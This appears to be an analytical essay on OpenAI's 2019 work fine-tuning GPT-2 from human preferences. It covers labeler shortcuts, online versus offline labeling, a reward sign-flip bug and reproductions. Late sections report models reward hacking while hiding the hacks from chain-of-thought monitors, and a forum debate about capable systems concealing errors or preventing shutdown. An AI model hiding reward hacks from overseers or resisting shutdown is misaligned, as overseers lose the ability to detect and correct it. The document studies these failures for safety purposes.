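The objection also applies to careful, honest labelers. A model trained on someone's choices should please that person more than a model trained on anything else. If the labelers prefer its output, the training has worked, but only in the sense that the reward model learned their taste and the policy learned to satisfy it. It is also unsurprising if they prefer the model's summaries to human ones, because the people who wrote those never saw the labelers' choices and could not adapt to them.

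This objection largely doesn't apply to the lead-3 results. Lead-3 isn't trained, so its 97% and 89% wins over human summaries can't come from a policy exploiting the reward model. They show that the labelers liked copied text for its own sake, or at least preferred it to the available human summaries. They are therefore better evidence of what the labelers valued than the copier's wins are.

A separate group of judges would reduce the circularity but not remove it, because judges hired and instructed in the same way might have the same habits. It is more useful to compare the labelers with people whose standard the project is supposed to meet. The 2019 team did this only after collecting the labels.

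### Asking for faults instead of favorites

When all four summaries have flaws, two honest labelers can disagree about which is best. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead. Two labelers may disagree about the worst fault but still accept that the other has found a real one, which makes poor labeling easier to spot.

The 2020 project provides some support for this. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve existing summaries with small edits, then showed the old and new versions to other people. They preferred the edited version roughly 85% of the time, which is higher than the usual agreement between two labelers in that project.

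Asking workers to correct summaries, however, gives them a reason to overlook faults. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people review AI-generated suggestions, notes that annotators and survey respondents tend to avoid answers that lead to extra work. It therefore predicted that people would make fewer corrections when correcting took more effort. A hurried worker who once looked for copied sentences could instead report that every summary was fine, so asking for corrections requires some check on workers who find no faults.

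### What the team changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues still had labelers compare summaries but changed almost everything else about the process. According to OpenAI's account of the project, the company hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour, so they had less reason to rush. New labelers went through paid training, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and discussed disagreements in video calls. They also collected labels in large batches between training runs. Labelers now compared two summaries at a time, and before reading the post they wrote down what they thought each summary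 meant, which exposed ambiguities. The new instructions put "essence" first, meaning how well the summary represents the post, and also asked whether it was concise and served the same purpose as the original.

On a test set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% (±2) of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% (±4) of the time. Random picks between two summaries agree half the time, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. One way to adjust is to measure how far each pairing got from chance to perfect agreement. Between researchers, this hardly changed, from 48% of the distance on Reddit in 2019 to 46% in 2020, but between labelers and researchers it rose from 17% to 54%. The task had apparently not become much easier for the researchers, so most of the improvement probably came from the labelers. Across the full training data, labelers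 and researchers agreed somewhat less often, about 73% of the time.

The better labels came with less copying in the larger of the two main models. Its Reddit summaries shared 46% of their word pairs with the post, down from 49% before preference training, while the smaller model's overlap rose from 49% to 53%. Both models had first trained on human summaries, which had already limited copying in 2019, so the reduction can't be credited entirely to the new labelers.

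The comparisons people agree on most are not always the most useful for training a reward model. People agree easily when one summary is obviously bad, but such comparisons teach the model little about subtler differences. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the 2020 data. The set with the least agreement produced the worst model, but a set with a range of agreement levels produced a more accurate model than the set with the most agreement. Stiennon and colleagues likewise found that dropping the workers who agreed least with them did not help.

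Other companies have worried less about whether labelers match researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic did not filter workers by agreement in its 2022 project on helpful and harmless assistants, though it banned a few who did very poor work. Anthropic hoped that a large and varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. This makes sense if the model should learn from people's different views, as it may need to with helpfulness. It would not have helped the 2019 team much, because adding labels from more people who share a habit doesn't average the habit out.

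### Do annotators still reward surface features?

Better pay and training did not remove all such preferences. The 2020 labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write as close to the length limit as they could. When OpenAI controlled for length, its larger model's win rate against human summaries fell from 70% to 65%. The reward model favored length more than people did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher only about two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

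*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports a similar problem with confident-sounding answers. People preferred a model's answers when they were made to sound more assertive, and the assertiveness also changed how people judged errors. Overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes.

The closest recent parallel to the 2019 copying is in how people judge citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and then chose between two anonymous answers from models with web search. People favored answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims. In their statistical model of the votes, irrelevant citations were associated with being chosen almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273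 and 0.285, where zero would mean no association). A citation, like a copied sentence, makes an answer look reliable, and few people check every link.

These voters were asking their own questions and weren't paid per task, so people seem to take such shortcuts even without a financial reason to hurry. But the findings are correlations, so answers with many citations may also be better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

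Experts appear to be harder to impress. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform, researchers vote on answers to scientific questions. They clearly preferred citations that supported the text, and length influenced their votes less than half as much as in *Search Arena*. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of these comparisons, controlling for length, content and the models involved. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Length made no clear difference. In a smaller data set, annotators with PhD-level training penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

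So the 2019 results don't mean that people always judge by the easiest cue. Knowing the subject and caring about the answer probably help, but the two platforms also attract different questions, so it's hard to credit expertise alone. Replacing people with language models wouldn't simply solve the problem, because Hou and colleagues found that two of the four models they tested as judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers to the same scientific questions.

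Some labels may not reflect any settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often make up an opinion on the spot, especially on questions of value. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They trust comparisons more when there is a clear difference in quality. Their consistency tests would also miss an error that matters here, because a labeler who always chooses the summary with the most copied sentences, or always reads "good summary" as "accurate summary", is perfectly consistent.

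Training can turn a mild human preference into a strong habit in the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) suggests that the usual training methods do this with features such as length and style by magnifying small quirks in the preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a related finding that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. It also warns that correcting for one feature can push training toward another. For example, suppressing length may encourage flattery or a confident tone. If the 2019 instructions had told labelers to penalize copying, the models might have paraphrased more, but they could also have learned some other feature that hurried labelers rewarded, such as confident-sounding errors.

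## Did more labels, or labels collected during training, help?

Labels collected during training probably helped the summarizers. Varying the number of labels between 15,000 and 60,000 made no consistent difference. Both conclusions are shaky, because the results come from one model per setting and training runs varied considerably.

### Why collect labels during training?

In offline collection, labelers judge only outputs from the reference model, so the reward model learns only from those. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data, and the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues used online collection to prevent this.

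The danger was greater for summaries than for the style tasks, where offline and online labels worked about equally well. The style policies had KL targets that held them close to the original model. The summarizers had no such targets and changed a lot, and the news model ended up copying nearly every sentence in its summaries from the article. GPT-2's original summaries probably included few made entirely of copied sentences, so a reward model trained offline would have had few examples from which to learn which summaries of that kind were good.

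### The labeling schedule

The team set in advance how many labels it wanted at each point in training:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

Here n is the number of outputs the policy has trained on, N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts, and N is the final total. Halfway through training, n/2,000,000 is 0.5 and the last factor is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so three quarters of the remaining N − N₀ labels have arrived.

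If the total is 60,000 labels and labelers supply 10,000 before training, the schedule requires about 31,900 labels a quarter of the way through training, 47,500 halfway through and 59,500 at the 90% mark. Collecting most labels early makes sense because a label can influence only later training. Setting N₀ equal to N gives the offline case, in which labelers supply every label before the policy starts to change.

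If labels fell behind schedule, the program paused the policy's training until they caught up. It also kept its requests about 1,000 labels ahead of schedule so that the labelers always had work. According to OpenAI, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the samples. With 1,000 queries open at a time, the labelers would produce about 2,000 labels an hour, or 50,000 in roughly a day.

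The researchers trained the reward model 20 times in each online run, once before the policy's training and 19 times during it. They spaced the retrainings evenly by number of labels, and because labels came in fastest at the start, about half of the retrainings fell in the first 30% of the run. Each time, they started again from the reference model and went once through all the labels collected so far. Continuing with the old reward model would have meant either training it repeatedly on the early labels, which risks memorization, or training it only on the newest ones.

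Most online queries showed four outputs from the current policy. A smaller stream of validation queries, sent at a constant rate, showed two from the policy and two from the reference model, so the team could measure how often labelers preferred the policy's outputs. The researchers also added these answers to the training data, and the label counts include them.

### Online against offline

For each data set, the team trained one summarizer on 60,000 offline labels and compared it with the online model trained on the same number. It also trained online models on 15,000 and 30,000 labels. The last two columns show how often, across 1,024 texts, a majority of labelers preferred the 60,000-label online model to the model in that row.

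| Model | Average ROUGE, Reddit | Average ROUGE, news | Main model preferred, Reddit | Main model preferred, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 labels, online | 10.1 | 29.6 | 79% | 47% |
| 30,000 labels, online | 11.0 | 27.0 | 40% | 62% |
| 60,000 labels, offline | 11.1 | 25.6 | 64% | 65% |
| 60,000 labels, online (main model) | 11.2 | 28.7 | – | – |

Labelers preferred the online model on almost two-thirds of the texts in both data sets, and it received roughly 60% of individual votes. ROUGE scores differed by about 3 points on news and hardly at all on Reddit.

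The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but the results table gives 64%. Nothing else in the paper supports the 71% figure, which may be left over from an earlier comparison.

The paper's main text describes online collection as necessary for the best results on summarization, and OpenAI's post reports that the offline strategy "performed poorly". But according to a footnote to the ROUGE results, training runs vary considerably, repeating them with human labelers is expensive, and the 3-point gap on news may be largely noise. "Poorly" is also relative, since the offline news model still scored 5 points higher than GPT-2 without preference training.

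The other online runs give some idea of the noise. On news, all three online models scored higher than the offline model, including the one with a quarter as many labels, but their own scores differed by 2.6 points, nearly as much as the gap in question. The best guess is that online collection helped, since the labelers favored it on both data sets, but another pair of runs could plausibly have shown a much smaller advantage.

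### Were 60,000 labels better than 15,000?

On Reddit, going from 15,000 to 60,000 labels seems to have helped a lot. The 60,000-label model beat the 15,000-label model on 79% of posts, and the 15,000-label model's ROUGE score was slightly below that of GPT-2 with no preference training. But the 60,000-label model lost to the 30,000-label model on 60% of posts. On news, the 60,000-label model beat the 30,000-label model but narrowly lost the human comparison with the 15,000-label model, which also had the highest ROUGE score of the three.

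The random choice of texts can't explain this. With 1,024 texts, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.5 percentage points, so a 40% win rate is more than six standard errors below 50%. Only the 47% on news is close enough to 50% to be a tie.

The second 30,000 labels made the Reddit summarizer worse and the news summarizer better. There is no obvious reason for more labels to have opposite effects, so variation between training runs is the more likely cause. Runs differ in their random starting weights and in the samples the policy generates. Online runs also differ in their labels, because people judge each policy's own outputs. A run that happened to get careful labelers could therefore beat a longer run that didn't, and Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to keep label quality high over long periods.

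"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports that more labels, up to 60,000, significantly improved results on both the Reddit and news data sets, but that the trend was less clear in human evaluations. The ROUGE scores support the reported improvement on Reddit, where they rise with each increase in labels. On news, they fall and then partly recover.

The same variation affects the online-offline comparison, because every figure in the table's last two columns comes from a single 60,000-label online run per data set. If the Reddit run turned out worse than usual by chance, as its loss to the 30,000-label model suggests, its 64% win rate against the offline model understates the advantage of online collection.

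### What online collection cost

Ziegler and colleagues list three difficulties with online collection. The first was the software, which ran data gathering, reward model training and reinforcement learning together in one distributed system, so a bug in any of them could stop the whole process. The second was that online collection made the method harder to study, because the team could not easily change one part and see the effect. To debug an online run, they often switched to offline for a while, for instance by training a reward model alone, and then switched back.

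The third problem was quality control, which the researchers considered the most damaging. They believed data quality was the limiting factor in the experiments and that online collection lowered it. They often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. By the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that worker's answers.

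Scale AI had to change its usual methods to return labels so quickly. In a November 2019 post, the company describes the problem as maintaining quality at scale without having labelers check each other's work. It found test questions automatically, by keeping the queries on which several trusted labelers agreed, and mixed them in with the real work.

In an online run, this system became less reliable as training went on. The test questions all used outputs from the original GPT-2. At the start, the real queries did too, so workers couldn't tell them apart, but the difference became visible as the policy changed. By the end of a news run, the real queries would have consisted almost entirely of copied sentences, while the test questions still showed summaries from the original GPT-2. A worker could have been careful on the tests and careless on everything else. Even an honest worker's test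 results would have been little evidence of how well that person compared copied summaries.

### Did online labeling produce the copiers?

Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper could easily give readers the impression that online labeling caused the copying, though they don't claim this. In a single sentence, they write that the 2019 project trained online and found the model highly extractive. They then present their own switch to large batches as one of two changes made to improve the labels.

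Ziegler and colleagues claim only that they failed to detect and penalize the labelers' shortcut because online collection had made quality control harder. On this account, online collection helped hide a habit that came from the labelers.

Offline labels could have reflected the same preference for copying, since they came from the same workforce and the instructions did not discourage it. The offline labelers were also just as rushed, because the team had expected online collection to be crucial and had asked for fast turnaround in the offline experiments too.

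The offline labelers would have seen enough copying to reward it. Before preference training, GPT-2 copied about 8% of the sentences in its news summaries. If each summary had three sentences and the copied ones were spread evenly, about 65% of queries would have contained at least one. Copied sentences probably clustered in certain summaries, which would lower that share, but many thousands of the 60,000 queries would still have contained one. A reward model could have learned from these examples to score copying highly.

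It is less clear whether the offline models became copiers. The paper's text and OpenAI's post give copying rates for GPT-2, the supervised model, the main online model and the combined model, but not for the offline one. The best clue is a remark in the paper's introduction that the offline model often gave inaccurate summaries. Copied summaries were nearly always accurate, so the offline model probably copied less than the online one.

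If so, online labeling increased copying by making the training work better. Labelers liked copied sentences, and fresh labels kept the reward model accurate about their preferences as the policy changed. The offline policy would have copied less because its reward model no longer predicted those preferences accurately, which would also explain why labelers liked its summaries less. Counting the copied sentences in the offline model's summaries would do much to settle the question.

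Better quality control might not have prevented the copying either. The trusted labelers had learned the task from the same instructions as the other workers. If they also favored copied text, a worker who did the same would have passed every test. To catch the habit, the company would have had to compare workers' labels with the researchers', which it did only sometimes and on a few examples.

### The proposal to collect labels in batches

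For future work, the team proposed a middle way between offline and online collection. Labelers would judge a large batch of outputs from the reference model. The researchers would train a reward model on these labels, keep it fixed while they trained the policy, and then send out a new batch of the policy's outputs for labeling. They would repeat this as needed, retraining the reward model each time on all the labels so far.

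When labels are collected in batches, each can take days instead of half an hour, which leaves time to check the workers and throw out bad data before training on it. Each part also runs separately, so the researchers can improve the reward model without changing the rest, but the reward model stays out of date for longer. Ziegler and colleagues cite a 2016 dialogue study by Jiwei Li and others as evidence that this need not matter much, since online and batched training performed similarly in its simulations.

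The team saw another benefit in active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people label. When filling a large batch, the program could pick outputs that the reward model is uncertain about or that differ from those already labeled. The team did not try this in 2019 and instead chose samples at random.

The 2019 online runs were already partly batched. Labels were half an hour old when they arrived, and they had no effect until the next of the 19 retrainings, up to about 3,000 labels later. Collecting labels in batches would mainly mean fewer, larger rounds.

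### What later comparisons found

Since 2024, several groups have compared online and offline training in more controlled experiments, and online training has usually performed better. But "online" often means something different in this research than it did in 2019, when people judged the policy's new outputs during training. In many later papers, it means only that the policy trains on its own new outputs, which a fixed reward model can score without new human labels. By that definition, even the offline GPT-2 models were trained online. Newer offline methods, such as the usual form of DPO, train directly on a fixed set of answers, without using new outputs from the policy.

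*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training on four sets of preference data, including the Reddit comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project. Both methods used the same loss function and started from the same human comparisons. The offline method trained on the compared answers. The online method used the comparisons to train a preference model, then used that model to evaluate the policy's new answers. A separate preference model scored the results in place of human judges.

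For a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally did better, and their best results were higher on all four data sets. The difference was largest on summarization and on a data set about helpfulness. If anything, the comparison's design favored the offline method, because the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for the online method. With both methods, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues had hoped to prevent this decline by collecting fresh labels.

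Tang and his co-authors then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the narrower range of the offline answers nor their lower quality convincingly explained it, and it persisted with larger models and a different type of loss function. The offline policies were better than the online ones at recognizing which of two answers people preferred, yet they wrote worse answers. The most reliable way to improve offline training was to use answers similar to those the starting model would write. The 2019 team had done this from the beginning, since all its offline labels were judgments of the starting model's own outputs.

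Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the training answers. They never updated it in offline training, updated it after every step in online training, and updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps in the "semi-online" runs. An automatic checker graded the mathematics answers, and a fixed reward model scored the answers to ordinary user requests.

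| Training | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % of comparisons won | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

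Math500 is a set of math problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test how well a model follows instructions, with versions of GPT-4 as judges. On math, updating every 100 steps worked as well as updating after every step, and both clearly beat offline training. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that fully online training may be unnecessary. Their results on following instructions are more mixed. Training with updates every 100 steps was too unstable with the settings they used for these tasks, and on Arena-Hard, updating every 10 steps did much worse than updating every step. Even the longest of these intervals is also much shorter than a round of human labeling, so the study only partly supports the 2019 proposal.

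The closest modern counterpart to the 2019 comparison is an experiment by Asghari and colleagues that varied when the labels were collected. Their offline method fits a reward model to choices between the starting model's answers, then trains the policy on its own outputs with that reward model fixed. Their "periodic" method, which is close to the batched proposal, collects 25,600 choices per round, or about eight rounds for 200,000 choices. After each round, it retrains both the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far. Their online method updates both models slightly after every 64 choices, without ever starting over.

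The researchers describe periodic training as a known improvement on offline training, with larger gains from shorter rounds, but each extra round requires training everything again. Updating continuously avoids this retraining, but earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers could delay the collapse by making smaller updates, or go back to a version of the policy from before it, but both remedies reduced performance. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, so that an answer the reward model scores as exactly average still becomes slightly more likely. They also tried learning from the choices without a reward model. This beat the offline method but did much worse than their online method with a reward model.

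Online collection accounts for only part of their main result, a more than tenfold reduction in labels compared with offline training. The best version also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses this to pick which answers to compare, much as Ziegler and colleagues had suggested with active learning. The projected thousandfold reduction at a million labels extrapolates well beyond the 200,000 prompts used in the experiment.

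The simulated labeler, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, could also answer immediately, and its labeling criteria did not change during a run. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of fresh labels without the quality problems that led the 2019 team to give up online collection. A company using human labelers would have to weigh the benefit of needing fewer labels against the difficulty of checking their quality quickly.

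Training on fresh outputs also doesn't correct a bias in the reward model or the labelers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments on user requests, the fixed reward model gave long answers higher scores, and the online and semi-online policies' answers grew longer during training. The researchers adjusted the reward for length when choosing which version of each model to keep. In 2019, new human labels could correct a reward model that predicted the labelers' preferences wrongly, but if the labelers liked copied sentences, more labels would only have reinforced the copying.

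## What happened when a bug reversed the reward?

In one of the team's runs on the positive-sentiment task, a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the program used the human labels backwards. The researchers slept while the model trained and discovered the mistake only after the run had finished. By then the model wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

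Ziegler and colleagues describe the incident in one paragraph and print no samples from the model. They call it remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A wrong sign usually ruins a training run in an obvious way, because the model learns nothing or produces nonsense. This model still wrote natural language, but it had become good at the opposite of the intended task.

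### Why did the model write sexually explicit text?

Labelers choosing the most "positive and happy" of four continuations had instructions to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. A gloomy continuation could still win if the other three were gloomier or explicit, but an explicit one should have won only if all four were offensive. A reward model trained on such choices will tend to give explicit text its lowest scores, so a policy trained to seek the lowest scores will write explicit text rather than merely sad text.

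The researchers say they instructed labelers to give explicit text "very low ratings", although labelers in the published experiments picked the best of four outputs instead of rating them. The incident may date from the earlier version of the project, in which labelers rated outputs from 1 to 10. In that case, explicit text would have received the lowest ratings, with much the same effect on the reward model.

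Explicit text could become more common than sad text even if the original model wrote it far less often. When the scores are reversed, the formula for the best policy multiplies each output's original probability by exp(−r/β). Suppose sad text scores −1, explicit text scores −3, β is 0.2, and sad text is originally 1,000 times as common. The factor is exp(5) for sad text and exp(15) for explicit text, so explicit text gains on sad text by a factor of about 22,000 and ends up about 22 times as common.

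The KL penalty would not have prevented this. Let p be the probability that the original model writes explicit text after a given opening. A policy that always writes explicit text but otherwise matches the original model has a KL divergence from it of −log p. If p is 1 in 100, the divergence is 4.6 nats. At 10 nats, the team's usual target for sentiment, p could be as low as 1 in 22,000. The original model had trained on novels, and one excerpt in the paper has a woman laying her hand on a man's bare back, so the model was probably well able to write explicit scenes.

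### Which signs did the bug reverse?

The paper's explanation is easy to misread. According to Ziegler and colleagues, reversing the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The normal reward is R = r − β log(π/ρ), where r is the reward model's score. If "the reward" means r, and both terms change sign, the policy maximizes:

−r + β log(π/ρ)

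Reversing the sign of the full reward, R, gives the policy a bonus for moving away from natural language. The policy should therefore produce gibberish, but that is not what happened.

The account makes sense if "the reward" means all of R. Reversing R turns the penalty into a bonus, and a second reversal, of the KL term alone, turns it back into a penalty:

−(r + β log(π/ρ)) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

This is inferred from the outcome, since the researchers did not publish the faulty code. A bug that reversed only the reward model's score would produce the same formula, so the model's behavior doesn't show which bug occurred.

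The earlier example with two possible outputs shows the difference. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their scores are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The table shows how often the best policy would write the second output, which people prefer.

| What changes sign | What the policy maximizes | Probability of the preferred output | Likely result with real text |
|---|---|---|---|
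| Nothing | r − β log(π/ρ) | 0.45 | Fluent and happy |
| All of R | −r + β log(π/ρ) | 1 | Gibberish |
| All of R, and the KL term once more | −r − β log(π/ρ) | 0.015 | Fluent, but what labelers reject |

In the last row, the first output's weight is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1 × exp(−2), or about 0.0135. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of about 0.985 for the first output and 0.015 for the second. Reversed training makes the preferred output, which already had a probability of only 0.1, even less likely.

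In the middle row, the policy always writes the output that people prefer, even though its reward is fully reversed. This happens only because that output was rare to begin with, so the bonus for its rarity (0.5 × 2.3 nats, or about 1.15) is larger than the one point lost for its score.

With real text, the rarest outputs are nonsense. If a policy settles on 24 tokens that each had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, the log ratio is about 330 nats. Even with β at 0.1, the bonus is about 33 points, while the scores of ordinary outputs have a standard deviation of 1. The program that adjusts β during style runs would make this worse, because it raises β when the policy drifts too far, which here would increase the bonus for drifting.

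The fluent output is therefore good evidence that the penalty still worked as a penalty. In the team's separate test, models trained without a penalty produced gibberish, and a reversed penalty would have pushed them even further from normal English. The incident also shows the limits of the penalty's protection, since it kept the text just as natural when the goal was the worst text as when it was the best.

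### Could a labeler have stopped it?

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that future projects let any labeler stop a training run that has gone wrong. The idea comes from Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly-line workers can pull when they see a problem, stopping the line if necessary.

The suggestion makes sense only if labelers were seeing the model's new outputs, as in an online run. In that case, they may have spent hours reading explicit text while the people who could stop the run were asleep. Scale AI's system sent back only the number of the chosen output, so labelers could not use it to report that all four were terrible. Careful labeling would have made things worse, because each honest choice improved the reward model's predictions of what people disliked, and the bug trained the language model to produce it.

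A cord would not have guaranteed a quick stop. Labelers had reason to expect some sexually explicit text because the instructions mentioned it. One person who sees a small share of the outputs also can't easily tell a few bad samples from a broken model. The program could instead pause after several complaints in a short time and wait for a researcher. An unnecessary pause would delay the run by a few hours.

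The team could also have caught the bug from its own measurements. In online runs, it used validation queries to track how often labelers preferred the policy's outputs to the reference model's. That rate starts near 50% and should rise. With the reward reversed, it would have dropped toward zero, and a simple rule could have paused the run. The KL divergence, however, might have looked normal.

The team also recommended collecting labels in batches, which would make the cord less useful. With batches, nobody needs to look at the policy's outputs until a round of training is over, so labelers would have nothing to react to during a bad run. A cord also only helps with failures that labelers recognize, so it wouldn't have stopped the summarizers from learning to copy, because the labelers liked copied sentences.

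### Would the same mistake be catastrophic in a stronger system?

In 2020, users of an online forum debated what the incident implied for much more powerful AI. The person who started the discussion had thought that futures worse than death would require extraordinarily bad luck. The GPT-2 incident suggested that a single sign error might be enough, because it could make a system that had learned what people value pursue whatever they most wanted to avoid.

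Several people thought this required too much else to go right. The system would need an accurate description of human values and training that worked almost perfectly apart from one sign. They also pointed out that sign errors are well known and people are already looking for them, so a subtler flaw is more likely to do serious harm. One participant had accidentally reversed signs many times, and the systems had failed to learn. This person estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that a system starting with no knowledge of the world would kill everyone before anyone noticed the error. People would see that something was wrong and switch it off, as OpenAI had done.

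The 2019 incident supports that reply less than it seems to. By the researchers' own account, the run finished before anyone noticed the problem, so nobody switched it off. GPT-2 could also already write before this training began, and reinforcement learning only changed what it wrote, so the wrong sign led to fluent text instead of a failure to learn. Developers still apply this kind of training to models that already have most of their abilities, and those models are now far more capable than GPT-2.

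Others in the discussion answered that people might not notice in time. A system could learn faster than expected, its developers could be careless or racing rivals, and a capable enough system could hide the problem or prevent a shutdown. A skeptic replied that a system needs time to learn the skills for deception, so the error would show up first. This argument, too, is more convincing for a system trained from scratch than for one that already has those skills when the faulty training begins.

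One participant thought that even a one-in-a-million chance of something so bad was probably far too high. They were reluctant to put the chance any lower because the mistake had already happened once at a major AI company, and they expected greater care to reduce the probability only about tenfold. They also thought another hour or so of reading the code could have prevented the bug. A skeptic agreed that such errors would happen again but did not expect them to affect the world much.

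All these probabilities were guesses, and a single incident with a text generator is little evidence for or against them. The skeptics are probably right about this error, at least while people read a model's output, because a few samples would have exposed it. Their argument is weaker for errors that leave the output looking normal.

### A less visible mistake in 2026

Several companies have trained models with a signal that could cause a less visible failure. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers read it to check for misbehavior. Developers try not to reward or penalize this reasoning during training, because a model could then learn to leave out the incriminating parts while behaving just as badly.

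OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the training signal. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI reports that it found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least Anthropic's second such incident.

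Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

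If hacks became 26% more common overall, the unmentioned ones became about four times as common. Someone who read only the model's reasoning could easily have concluded that it was cheating less. Finding these hacks required checking the model's solutions and comparing them with what it had written about them, whereas anyone awake to read the faulty GPT-2 model's output could have spotted its problem.

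## Can the results be reproduced, and what survives of the method?

A 2023 reproduction matched the training runs for the style tasks but could not get a summarizer to copy sentences from the source text, as the 2019 models did. An earlier attempt to use OpenAI's code for music and poetry produced no clear improvement. The learned reward and the KL penalty are still standard in 2026, but PPO now has strong competitors.

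### What OpenAI released

Ziegler and colleagues released code for training a reward model and then fine-tuning GPT-2 on its scores. The code covers only offline training and works only with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They also released fine-tuned versions of this model and some of the human labels from their main experiments. The labels don't quite match the released models, because the labelers judged text written by the 774-million-parameter version.

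OpenAI released the code in the repository *lm-human-preferences*, but did not include the program that collected labels. It has marked the repository as an archive. OpenAI has since moved the files to a different cloud service and warns that the code may no longer work.

Anyone who wanted to check the summarization results therefore had to either rebuild the missing parts or use a model with about a sixth as many parameters and a different way of collecting labels.

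### An attempt with music and poetry

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, tried the code on music and poetry between November 2019 and January 2020. He collected about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training and sampling.

At first the music model could not learn from the ratings, because of the rule that gives −1 to any continuation without a period in the right place. Tunes written as text don't have sentences that end in periods, so every sample scored −1. Only the KL penalty still varied, and it penalizes moving away from the original model. The ratings could have no effect until Gwern removed the rule.

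Even then, the model did not clearly improve. Its samples won 93 of 210 blind comparisons, or 44%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 38% to 51%. The training may have made no difference, but a large improvement is very unlikely.

Gwern thought he had too few ratings and found that the reward model was easy to fool. He had 7,400, far fewer than the 60,000 used for summaries but more than the 5,000 that were enough for style. The style tasks may have been easier because "positive and happy" matched something GPT-2 had already learned from ordinary text. Musical quality is harder to define, and a small language model had probably learned less about it.

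Gwern also argued for optimizing text directly against the reward model, without training a policy. PPO receives one score for a finished sample and has to find out by trial and error which tokens contributed to it. But the reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how changing any part of the input would affect the score. He proposed using this information to improve the text.

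This could greatly reduce the amount of sampling. It would also search very efficiently for the reward model's mistakes, which is a serious drawback if the reward model is easy to fool. Something would still have to keep the text natural, as the KL penalty does for a policy. The method is also technically difficult because the calculation produces small continuous changes, but tokens can only be replaced whole.

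### The 2023 reproduction

Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra rebuilt the 2019 code with newer software and described the work in Hugging Face's study of the code's details. They first got the original program running so that they could compare the two versions. It ran only on a machine with eight GPUs of a particular type, which only Amazon's cloud service offered. Some of OpenAI's data had been corrupted or lost, so they replaced it with similar public data. Their version of BookCorpus, for example, had spaces around punctuation, so the excerpts looked slightly different from those used in 2019.

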